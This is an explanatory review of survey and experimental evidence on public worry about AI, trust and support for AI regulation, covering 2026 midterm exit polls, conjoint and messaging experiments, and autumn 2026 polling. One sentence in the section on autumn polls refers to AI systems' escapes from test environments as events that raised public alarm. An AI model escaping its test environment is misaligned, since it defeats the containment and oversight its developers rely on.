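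By November AI had become an election issue. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 6 per cent for salience, because voters can name any number of major factors but only two top issues. In a CBS News exit poll (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about nine in ten said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

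The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, and much of the political activity focused on the data centres. Voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August survey in which people explained their opposition in their own words. About 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, and 10 per cent their utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

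The autumn polls therefore overturn part of what Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025. Extinction is no longer a subject that most Americans ignore, and liberals have become much more worried about it. This growth in worry may owe more to events than to warnings, because the escapes from test environments, the resignations and the executives' appeals all came within a few months. There is still no good evidence that warnings of extinction get people to act. In the clearest case of voters acting on AI, they were concerned about water, noise and electricity prices.

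## What is known about trust and support for regulation

Few Americans put AI at the top of their concerns when they vote, but many want the government to restrict it. Several surveys have found that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to want strict rules. Researchers know much less about whether warnings of catastrophe make people want rules they did not want before, and about whom people would trust to write the rules.

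### Perceived danger and support for limits

The most detailed American evidence comes from a survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, around the time of the extinction statement. The sample closely matched the census by age, education, ethnicity, gender, income and region. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to compare how dangerous people thought AI was with how far they wanted to restrict it.

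Participants rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Extinction had the lowest average rating, 3.9, just below the midpoint, and harm to future generations had the highest, 5.1. Bullock and colleagues averaged the four ratings into one score for perceived danger.

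One survey measured support for weaker rules by asking about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down. For stronger rules, it asked about bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres big enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans, so respondents were about as willing to prohibit some kinds of AI as to slow it down. The questions did not require them to consider the drawbacks of a ban.

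Perceived danger predicted support better than anything else in the survey. Its correlation was 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Age, income or trust could explain some of that, so Bullock and colleagues also compared people who were similar in those respects. Among similar people, each extra point of perceived danger went with about half a point more support for slowing AI and 0.6 of a point more for bans.

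These figures are weak evidence about views on catastrophe in particular, because only one of the four danger statements mentions extinction. Someone who worried only about scams and lost jobs could still get a fairly high score. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say. Because agreeing raised the score on every statement about danger or bans, that habit alone would produce some correlation. The score for slowing AI is less affected because it includes a statement opposing regulation.

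### Trust in government, companies and AI

The same survey measured people's trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems. The government score combined a direct question about trust (average 3.1 out of 7) with two on whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The company score combined a direct question about trust (average 3.4) with two on whether the makers of language models put safety before profit and whether they can control every version of an AI. For AI systems, people rated their trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing programs.

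The table shows the results when Bullock and colleagues analyzed all the factors together. Each figure is the change in support associated with a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in the belief on the left.

| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
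| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

When asked directly, people who trusted government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). According to the paper's abstract, people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this is true only after the statistical adjustments.

The relationship between trust in government and support for regulation changes sign when trust in companies and AI is held constant. This is because people who trust government also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68), and people who trust companies see less need for limits. Among people with the same level of trust in companies and in AI, those who trust government more want somewhat more regulation. This effect shrinks to 0.08 when trust in government is measured only by the direct question. Raising people's trust in general might therefore reduce their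 support for regulation.

### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Wanting regulation leaves open what it should aim at and who should write it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put those choices to 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using a method called a conjoint experiment. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. Every proposal had three features, which a computer set at random:

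- its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety or to strengthen technological innovation
- its authors were either government authorities or technology firms
- it applied either nationally or internationally

Because the features were random, the safety proposals had the same mix of authors and levels as the innovation proposals. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must have been the reason.

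People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a safety proposal than an innovation proposal (about 56 per cent against 44 per cent). Their preferences for government over technology firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at 2.9 points each. These figures are averages, and preferences differed greatly between countries.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
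|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

*Percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be chance.*

An agreement to create an international AI agency would need the United States and China most, but the last column shows that they are the two countries where people did not prefer international rules. Americans were indifferent, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This gives some support to starting with military AI, as Trump and Xi did in Shenzhen.

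The experiment did not mention extinction, nuclear weapons or pandemics. "Safety" meant protection from AI harms at work, in policing and in war. Participants also had to choose one of two regulations. When asked separately whether AI requires regulation, they gave an average answer of 5.3 out of 7, which suggests that few would have wanted to reject both.

On that general question, worry mattered much less than in the American survey. The correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting regulation was only 0.11. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which people enthusiastic about AI can also accept, while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI down or banning some of it. Participants in China were the most optimistic about AI and also the most in favour of regulating it. Worry had a clearer effect on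 the kind of rules people chose, since those who saw AI as a risk more strongly preferred safety over innovation.

People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these advantages. Most officials and executives belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much the rest of the public wants caution.

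### What people think of the rules they have

By June 2023, about 90 per cent of Germans thought there should be legal requirements for AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews that the polling firm Forsa conducted with 1,506 people that month for the German government. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the answers it depends on, with a probability for every combination. Researchers can fix one answer and work out how the others are likely to change.

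Support for legal requirements depended most on what people thought of the European Union's AI law, which was still a proposal. Among those who considered it not strict enough, 93 per cent wanted legal requirements, compared with 92 per cent of those who considered it appropriate and 73 per cent of those who considered it too strict. Most of this last group therefore wanted a milder law rather than no law. Only 23 per cent of participants had heard of the EU rules, so many must have been judging a law they knew little about.

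Fear of losing control of AI affected how strict people wanted the rules to be, but made little difference to whether they wanted rules at all. Of those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48 per cent said the EU law was not strict enough, compared with 17 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. Combining the two sets of probabilities gives support for rules of about 91 per cent among the most fearful and 88 per cent among the least, so a frightening message could persuade few additional people to support regulation.

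Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance which factors could be causes and which could be effects in some cases. For example, they assumed that opinions about AI do not influence how people vote, which is reasonable. The interviews cannot show whether fear makes people think the law is weak or whether distrust of the law makes people more afraid.

### Why worry and support can go together without one causing the other

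In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, half are cautious by temperament and half are easy-going. Among the cautious, 80 per cent worry about AI and 80 per cent want strict rules, while both figures are 20 per cent among the easy-going. In this example, temperament influences both worry and the wish for rules, but worry has no effect on the wish for rules.

| | Worried, wants strict rules | Worried, does not want them | Not worried, wants strict rules | Not worried, does not want them |
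|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cautious people | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 500 easy-going people | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Whole town | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 |

Suppose that 68 per cent of the worried people in a town want strict rules, compared with 32 per cent of the others, and that the gap comes from differences in temperament rather than from worry itself. A campaign that made another 200 people worry would win no new supporters, because it would leave their temperaments unchanged. The number of people who want strict rules would stay at 500, although a campaigner who relied on the 36-point gap would expect it to rise by 72.

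Real people are not like the residents of this town, but something similar could explain part of the survey results. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which analyses a survey of 3,524 American adults, identifies a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology as important influences on attitudes to AI. Bullock and colleagues adjusted for age, income and politics but not for temperament, and they acknowledge that their data could not show causation. The effect could also run the other way, if people who dislike big technology companies want rules first and then find the warnings convincing.

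### Experiments that measured support for rules

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments measured concern, not support for rules, and Kestin and Soares did not ask their Harvard audience about regulation.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, three of which read an article about AI. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, another took a hopeful tone and described promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

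All three groups that read an article supported a federal AI regulator, similar to the one that approves drugs, more than the control group did. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. It also raised the share of people who rated the existential risk as extremely high, from 2 to 9 per cent.

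The best available evidence that reading about AI catastrophe can increase support for regulation is Johanna's unpublished dissertation. She asks readers to treat it with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could account for the results. She thinks the hopeful article worked partly because it convinced readers that regulation would be effective. That is plausible and fits older research on fear, but she did not assign that belief at random, so other differences between readers could explain its link to support for regulation.

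Milder warnings can also increase support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which messages about AI replacing jobs had this effect among people who knew more about technology. In a larger experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. The bad news lowered people's rating of that effect by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but it raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, which was barely statistically significant even by a lenient standard.

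### Who gives the warning

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, telling some participants that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from a news outlet. This made almost no difference to participants' beliefs or to the policies they supported. The paper cites a similar result from a 2019 study of home heating, in which the content of a message mattered but not who delivered it.

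Neither experiment included the people who have most prominently compared AI with nuclear weapons, mostly executives, politicians and famous researchers. A scientist and a journalist both seem fairly neutral, while the head of an AI company has money at stake. There seem to be no experiments that attribute the same AI warning to a scientist, an executive and a politician.

The worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei did not convince conservatives in Engagious' focus groups. According to the firm's *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), it had planned to move from people's everyday concerns about AI to catastrophe and then to the need for regulation, and had not expected to need a real incident as part of that argument.

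Otherwise the evidence is indirect and comes from other subjects. In experiments published in 2016, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that Americans considered climate researchers less credible if they had large carbon footprints. People could likewise find an executive less credible for saying AI might kill everyone while continuing to build it. Or they could reason that someone who warns against their own product is probably sincere.

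In 2021, Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines from either Republican or Democratic politicians. Those who saw the Republican endorsement were about 7 per cent more willing to be vaccinated than those who saw the Democratic one. Politicians may also be able to shift their own supporters' views on AI, in either direction.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI with a social purpose. The experiments did not test whether expert agreement can make people more worried about AI, which is how the 2023 extinction statement used it. AI researchers may also have less public goodwill than other scientists. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues,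 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, though their views of AI scientists divided less along party lines.

### Whether alarm costs the speaker trust

Readers in the Oxford experiment found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, but it still raised their estimate of the danger the most. Its lower credibility therefore weakened its effect without cancelling it. The experiment measured trust in an article, and a speaker who repeats the same warning for years might lose more credibility.

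The evidence from climate research is mixed and, again, indirect. In a 2011 study by Feinberg and Willer, students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading an article with a bleak ending. An article that ended with possible solutions did not have this effect. Their first experiment had fewer than 100 students, so it only weakly supports the common advice never to frighten people.

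In an experiment that Kotcher and colleagues reported in 2017, 1,235 Americans each read one of six posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only described findings, while others urged action. Calling for action on climate change did not damage the scientist's credibility, but recommending more nuclear power stations did. If the same holds for AI, researchers who sign open letters can safely ask for action in general but risk losing part of their audience if they name a controversial remedy.

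### American opinion in autumn 2026

AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, two weeks after Trump's hoax posts. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The share of Americans who said AI was advancing too quickly had not clearly risen since the start of the year, despite the autumn's alarming news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February, and a May poll cited by YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, so its figure might otherwise have been higher.

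The parties may have moved apart, however. Around 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent, a gap of 22 points, up from 5. Trump's posts could have caused this, given how party endorsements affected Republicans' views of vaccines. But the two pollsters used different methods, and nobody has published a before-and-after comparison by one pollster that would separate his effect from that summer's other events.

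Still, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats emphasized limiting environmental harm more, and Republicans emphasized economic growth and competing with countries such as China more. Agreement on human control is weak evidence of agreement on policy, because almost nobody opposes it. Both a person who wants a ban on superintelligence and a person who thinks companies already have their systems under control can support it.

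Americans had little confidence in the politicians who would have to act on AI. Only 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling it. When asked which party would do better, 23 per cent said the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought it was better equipped to deal with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

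The seven-country survey is still the most useful guide to opinion outside the United States, although it predates the events of 2026. Participants generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their own governments, especially in India and South Africa. Yet on average they slightly preferred governments to write the rules, and so did those who trusted technology companies most. People seem able to distrust a government and still want it to regulate AI, perhaps because they don't think companies should regulate themselves.
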